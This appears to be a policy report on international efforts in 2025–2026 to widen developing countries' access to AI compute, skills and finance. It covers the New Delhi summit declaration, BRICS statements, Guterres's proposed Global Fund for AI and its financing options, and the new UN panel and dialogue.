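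In the passage that matters most for AI capacity, participants "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" and describe these resources as critical to enabling all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI" for their citizens. The word "develop" is a small success for India's framing because it covers making AI.

The declaration does not oblige anyone to provide what it recognises as important. It does not use the word "compute", specify a sum of money or include a commitment to transfer technology. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The G77 had opposed that qualifier in the Compact talks, but this declaration contained no promise of technology transfer for it to weaken.

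Press counts differ because the number of endorsers grew after the summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) put the total on 21 February at 88, including two international organisations and 86 countries. Sambad English's *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought it to 91. The official list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

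The United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and all 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, as did every BRICS member except South Africa. But only about 40 of the G77's more than 130 members endorsed it, and only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Some of the others may not have attended. Even so, the declaration has much less claim to represent developing countries than a G77 statement does, although its content is meant for them.

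### The Charter and the Commons

The declaration refers to several new initiatives, most relevantly the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which participants describe as "a voluntary and non-binding framework to promote access to foundational AI resources". The charter is also meant to support locally relevant innovation and resilient AI ecosystems, while respecting national laws.

| Initiative | What it offers | Participants' wording | Compute or money in the declaration |
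|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for access to AI resources | "Take note" | None |
| Global AI Impact Commons | A platform for spreading successful uses of AI | "Take note" | None |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and best practices | "Recognize the development" | None |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooled research capabilities among participating institutions | "Take note" | None |

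The two Commons apply the approach of digital public infrastructure to AI. Suppose an Indian state has a tool that helps farmers identify crop diseases. Through the Global AI Impact Commons, a ministry in Senegal could learn how the tool works and adapt it. The Trusted AI Commons could then supply tests to check whether the adapted version is reliable. This would be useful and cost little, but the ministry would still have to find the computing power to run the tool.

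The science network comes closest to sharing scarce resources, since participants want it to "pool AI research capabilities across regions". That might include computing time, but it might equally mean joint projects and staff exchanges, and contributions are voluntary.

By endorsing the declaration, governments took note of the Charter but did not join it. The declaration does not name an operator, a secretariat or a budget for the Charter or either Commons, so a government that wanted access to AI resources could not find out from it where to apply.

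In a separate commitment, organisations and governments undertook to develop data sets, benchmarks and expertise for evaluating AI in under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This addresses part of Sahdev's complaint. Good tests show where a model works poorly in a language, and companies can then fix the problems, though somebody still has to collect the training data.

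### Was a voluntary text worth having?

A government can endorse the whole declaration without changing anything. The declaration has no reporting requirement or deadline, so it would be hard even to show that a government had fallen short.

Deccan Chronicle reported major investment commitments at the summit, but the declaration does not direct any of that money to other developing countries. Data centres in India will help Indian users first. They could also serve neighbouring countries, and a larger Indian market might attract suppliers to the region, but both depend on what companies decide to do. Although a host is entitled to seek investment, counting it as a result for the Global South is harder to justify.

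In the summit's defence, its voluntary terms got the United States and China to endorse the same text. This was harder in 2026 than two years earlier. The United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 but endorsed the one in New Delhi. Since American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and American companies design most of the best chips, an agreement on access without the two countries would have limited value.

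The defence is accurate, but the two powers had already joined the consensus on both General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so India only restored some of that agreement after a bad year. From the G77's point of view, the declaration also has serious drawbacks, because it leaves out both public finance and the UN. India may have needed those omissions to get American support, although no available account of the drafting confirms this.

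The summit changed very little for governments looking for chips, but it might be useful to those looking for software, tests and examples to copy if the hosts and their partners keep the platforms running.

### AI under India's BRICS chairmanship

India also chaired BRICS in 2026, which gave it a second opportunity to promote its Global South agenda. Foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May, but divisions over the war involving Iran prevented a joint statement. India instead issued the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), which carries less weight.

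In their paragraph on AI, the ministers described international cooperation on "enhancing accessibility of AI resources" as essential, especially for the Global South. They congratulated India on the summit but did not mention the Charter or the Commons, and in the next sentence they acknowledged China's AI conference in Shanghai. They also committed to implementing the 2025 BRICS statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance.

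The paragraph contains no request for money, although ministers made such requests elsewhere in the same document. They urged developed countries to provide "adequate, effective, predictable, timely and accessible financial resources" for biodiversity, and encouraged donors to make ambitious contributions to a Brazilian-backed fund for tropical forests. They also praised the New Development Bank, which BRICS countries founded, for financing infrastructure, but did not connect it with AI.

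On technology transfer, the ministers restored the qualifier "on mutually agreed terms", which BRICS leaders had left out of their 2025 AI statement. The 2026 passage is about manufacturing and supply chains, so it does not directly replace the earlier wording. A more practical item was a task force on submarine cables between BRICS countries. Faster links would make it easier to use computing power abroad, if someone made it available.

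BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration on 12 September, recognising that AI presents immense opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development for all (Zhang, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026). The wording is nearly identical to a sentence from May. In October, members of BRICS parliaments meeting in New Delhi supported equitable access to AI for the Global South (IANS, *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026).

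The BRICS science academies, which can only recommend spending, argued in a joint statement from the Indian National Science Academy (INSA, 2026) that AI in farming also needs investment in connectivity, digital literacy and advisory services for farmers. They treated AI as a complement to farm advisers, not a replacement for them.

### India and a UN fund

India's position on the UN's role varies with the forum. The BRICS leaders' declaration of September 2026, published by El Ciudadano as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), affirms the UN's central role in the international system generally. The AI summit's declaration doesn't mention the UN, and this omission is better evidence of India's position because India had the most influence over the wording there.

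There is less evidence of India's position on funding. India took note of the proposed funding mechanism in April 2024, and in May 2026 it and the other BRICS foreign ministers took note of the Compact's adoption. India also hosted the New Delhi summit where Guterres appealed for the fund, but none of this establishes whether it would back a UN fund or UN-run computing facilities. India's own initiatives rely on national budgets for chips and voluntary sharing for almost everything else, and they would work in much the same way without the UN fund.

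## UN financing and institutions after the Compact, 2025–2026

The Compact had asked Guterres for voluntary financing options, and he presented them on 2 July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), document A/79/966. He again made the fund the central proposal. It would start with 1 to 3 billion dollars, ten to thirty times the launch target that negotiators dropped from the Compact in 2024.

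### Minimum irreducible AI capacity

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. In tier 0, connectivity and electricity are unreliable, compute is scarce, and most governments have no national AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have basic compute in universities or government institutions and are trying out AI in areas such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries develop foundation models. Countries in the two lowest tiers find it extremely hard to attract private investors because the returns are too low for the risk.

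"Minimum irreducible AI capacity" is what a country needs to move from tier 0 to tier 1. It combines a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models with a national strategy and international collaboration. A country that has it can test AI in public services, write informed regulation, build its own data sets and take a meaningful part in international talks. In practice this might mean a national AI centre with a small computer, some rented cloud capacity, and staff who can adapt an existing model to a local language, but it does not include training a large model from scratch.

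Guterres expected the minimum to be similar in most countries at first, but he did not express it in chips, trained staff or dollars per country, so the estimate of $1 billion to $3 billion is hard to check. The money would help only "a cohort of countries" move up a tier over two to four years, so the estimate does not cover the full cost of closing the AI divide.

He thought a new fund was necessary despite very large funding announcements elsewhere. An African AI summit, for example, had resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. But several such announcements did not include a source for the money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might receive nothing.

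### The financing options

| Option | Who would provide the money | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Core contributions | Governments and foundations | Donors pay into a common fund, which makes grants for projects that countries propose |
| Digital transaction contribution | A group of large technology platforms | Each platform donates 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions |
| Digital asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and blockchain services | They donate a small amount per transaction |
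| Co-financing | Multilateral development banks | Bank loans add to the fund's grants |
| AI development bonds | Investors at first, donor governments later | Donors pledge payments over many years, and bonds backed by the pledges raise the money immediately |
| Debt swaps | Creditor governments | A creditor cancels debt if the debtor invests an equivalent amount in AI capacity |
| Blended finance | Private investors and local banks | Grants absorb some of the risk of investing in local AI companies |

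The digital transaction contribution would raise 3 billion dollars only if the platforms handled 6 trillion dollars of eligible transactions at the higher rate, or 30 trillion at the lower one. Guterres cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over 2.5 billion dollars since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. The precedent is not very encouraging. The charge took almost two decades to raise less than the top of the AI fund's starting range, and governments such as France's made it compulsory for passengers, whereas technology companies could decline to join the digital contribution.

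The bonds follow a scheme that pays for vaccines, in which donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The bonds make money available sooner, but donors still have to repay the bondholders. Guterres considered bonds particularly suitable for large infrastructure such as data centres. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but AI chips become obsolete in a few years, so donors could still be paying for chips that nobody uses.

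Debt swaps require no new cash from the creditor, but the debtor has to fund the investment. A country that owed 50 million dollars would invest that amount in AI at home instead of repaying it. If it could not have repaid the debt, it would have to cut other spending. Guterres thought blended finance would probably work only once a country had the minimum capacity. For the poorest countries, that leaves mostly grants, which depend on donors' budgets.

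### How the fund would spend and who would decide

An administrative agent would run the fund, and a steering committee would guide its operations. Donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would sit on the committee. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and close once it had met its goals. Guterres did not specify how many seats recipients would have, a number that is likely to matter a great deal to the G77.

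One way to pay out the money is to tie grants to results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A country might receive the next instalment after opening its AI centre or training an agreed number of engineers. This protects donors but could delay payments to the governments with the weakest administrations, which need the money most.

Guterres also proposed two mechanisms that could work without a large fund. A coordination platform would help funders avoid duplicating one another's projects but would not finance any itself. A matching service would connect countries with in-kind contributions, such as computing credits or training. He invited states to create AI capacity-building centres and offer them to a UN-supported network.

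### What 3 billion dollars would buy

*From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (UN News, 2026) reports that Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

An equal split of 3 billion dollars among the G77's roughly 134 members would give each about 22 million, compared with about 0.75 million from the 100 million in the Compact's zero draft. As a rough guide to what this could buy, renting one GPU around the clock for a year would cost about 6,100 dollars at India's subsidised price of about 70 US cents per hour in March 2026.

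| Fund size | Share per G77 member | Chips it could rent for one year at India's subsidised price |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.75 million | About 120 |
| $3 billion | $22 million | About 3,650 |

These figures are generous, because a country paying commercial prices would get fewer chips and would also have to pay for staff, data and electricity from the same money. If it spent a quarter of the larger share on compute over four years, it could rent fewer than 230 chips at a time. That would still be useful to a university or health ministry that adapts existing models. But 22 million dollars is less than a quarter of the price of Brazil's planned supercomputer, and the whole 3 billion dollars is only about three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

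Guterres, however, wanted to start with the lowest tiers rather than divide the money equally. These tiers probably consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The three groups include 92 states, and an equal share for each would be about 33 million dollars.

### The new UN bodies and the G77

The General Assembly made faster progress on institutions than on financing. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, setting up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq, which chaired the G77 that year, announced that the group would join the consensus. According to the G77, Kenya had represented the group in eight months of negotiations. The group said it had been flexible, but warned that this did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building.

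The G77 welcomed Guterres's financing report a month later, at the launch of the Dialogue, calling it "an important contribution to discussions", which is not an endorsement of any particular option. In January 2026 it welcomed the report again and asked for financing and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries".

On 8 April 2026 Uruguay, the new chair of the G77, commented on the plan for the first Dialogue. The G77 wanted more attention to financing and noted that the Global Fund on AI "appears to be absent" from the document. It suggested discussing the fund in the session on capacity-building, and asked for the travel support promised to developing countries in resolution 79/325 and for time to discuss AI's use of energy, water and minerals. In May the G77 called for stronger financing mechanisms and "adequate, predictable and accessible financial resources".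 This was close to the language on means of implementation that it had lost in the Compact talks.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries. There the G77 set out four priorities:

- making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, including support for universities, regulators and research centres
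- putting innovative voluntary financing options into operation
- using the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical cooperation, not only to exchange views
- making the Panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN system work together

The group had complained about the fund's absence three months earlier, but this time it referred to Guterres's report without naming the fund. It may have chosen the Compact's wording because all states had already accepted it, or because some members were keener than others on a new fund, but its statement does not make the reason clear. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, named the fund and called for its establishment in its own statement to the Dialogue.

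The G77 had good reason to expect support from other governments. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), governments were the only group in the consultations before Geneva to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The co-chairs' summary, published in September, noted calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, but it did not commit anyone to invest.

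### The Panel on the concentration of compute

The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that, in 2025, the United States had 75% of the combined computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Europe, Japan and the Gulf states share that last 10%, so most G77 members must have very little. The figures cover where large known clusters are located and don't measure who can use them. For example, a researcher in Kenya can rent a chip in Virginia if there is money to pay for it.

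The Panel found similar concentration in AI models and chips. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. At several steps of the chip supply chain, a single supplier has at least 80% of the market, as Nvidia does in AI chip design. The G77 had complained in May that the countries and companies in control were "mainly from the North". That description fits the United States, but China, which produced the second-highest number of notable models, joins the group's statements.

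The Panel said that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. It suggested that coalitions might have to pool compute, money and talent, and that financing from several kinds of donors, including the proposed Global Fund, "may help". The Panel has no mandate to prescribe policy, so it could not have supported these measures much more strongly.

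In November, a further Panel brief, UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found that countries do not need to develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and that compute is only part of what they need. AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. These findings support the modest purpose of Guterres's fund more than a race to build national supercomputers.

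### The fund and the network in December 2026

| | Global Fund for AI | UN network of capacity-building centres |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proposal; no General Assembly decision to create it on record | States are nominating centres |
| Commitments | No public pledges | Centres from more than 20 countries by July 2026 |
| Money paid | None on record | None on record |
| Services delivered | None | None on record |

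Guterres promised in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to present recommendations for the fund "soon", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). There is no public sign that he has done so. On 23 November, UN News still described the fund as a proposal in a report carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building has made more progress. Guterres said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. But a nomination requires little new spending, because a government can put forward an institute it already funds. The network will add something once engineers from countries without such an institute can train at these centres or use their computers.

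In September, 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Much of the discussion was about the safety and control of advanced systems. Guterres's main proposal was a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, and he took it to a special summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November.

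The organisers of the Bridgetown summit expected pledges but had not planned a negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

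Regional pools of computing power would make sense for small states. Barbados alone might struggle to fully use a large cluster, but a dozen Caribbean countries could share one and split the running costs. The proposal still needs a host, a budget and rules for allocating computing time. Safety could also become a new argument for funding, since countries need computers and trained staff to test AI models in their own languages. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made a related point before the summit when he said that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six.

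Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the fund will lose its most prominent advocate before it has any public donors. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the timing critical for AI governance in general. Guterres's successor could take up the fund but would not be obliged to. The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is the last that the General Assembly has authorised so far.

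### The American position

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

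Both men were objecting to international control, and neither mentioned money for training or compute in the remarks quoted. A fund with voluntary contributions would not control American AI, and the United States could let others set it up without paying in. The United States took part in Geneva at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth. Developing countries that acquired AI capacity would presumably buy American products, so their aim is compatible with the American one.

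Even so, the objection may partly apply to the fund. Part of the minimum capacity is the ability to regulate AI, including with guidelines based on human rights, and a government that dislikes global governance might not want to pay for that through the UN. The United States has also been building its own coalition, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expects to fund three projects under it, worth between $1 million and $50 million. These would start with tracking shipments through Panama's ports, which is very different from giving researchers compute.

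### Southern critics of the UN's approach

Some organisations in developing countries think the UN is asking for the wrong thing. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, coalitions of 45 and 26 civil society groups, issued a joint statement before the Geneva meeting. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* summarises their objection that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and hold over 90% of its data centre capacity. The coalitions think bringing more countries into this system would leave its "neocolonial structures" in place.

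They want rich countries to pay a larger share of the cost, under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate negotiations. They also propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would be a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres, open to researchers from developing countries. Unlike under Guterres's fund, the public would own the machines. The facility would also cost far more than a small national AI centre, and it would still need chips bought from the companies that the coalitions criticise.

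The Canadian-based researcher McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, similarly argues that the fund could deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce if it relies on technology companies for money, computing credits or models. Guterres's report gives some grounds for this worry. It suggests that companies charge cost price, or less than the market rate, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A ministry that builds its systems on free credits from one cloud provider may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out.

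The risk depends on what the fund buys. Cash that a country can spend with any supplier creates less dependence than credits from one company. Models with downloadable weights can run on a country's own machines, where the developer cannot cut off access. In both cases, countries would still need imported chips.

### China's parallel route

China promotes AI capacity-building both inside and outside the UN. It followed its July 2024 General Assembly resolution with an action plan that September. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends at the UN, an informal group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. China has also nominated a centre for the UN's network.

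China's more ambitious project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it around the time of the Shanghai conference in July 2026. They do not name the signatories, and there is no official list to confirm the number or show whether Brazil or India signed. Lula said in New Delhi that such an organisation could not replace the UN, but this does not rule out Brazilian membership, since a country can belong to both.

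Twenty-nine states would be less than a quarter of the G77's membership, so the new organisation cannot yet claim to represent developing countries. But China makes its own AI models and has the second-largest share of the world's computing power. If China offered members computing power or training on good terms, some governments might well prefer that to waiting for a UN fund. They would then depend on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones, or as well as them.
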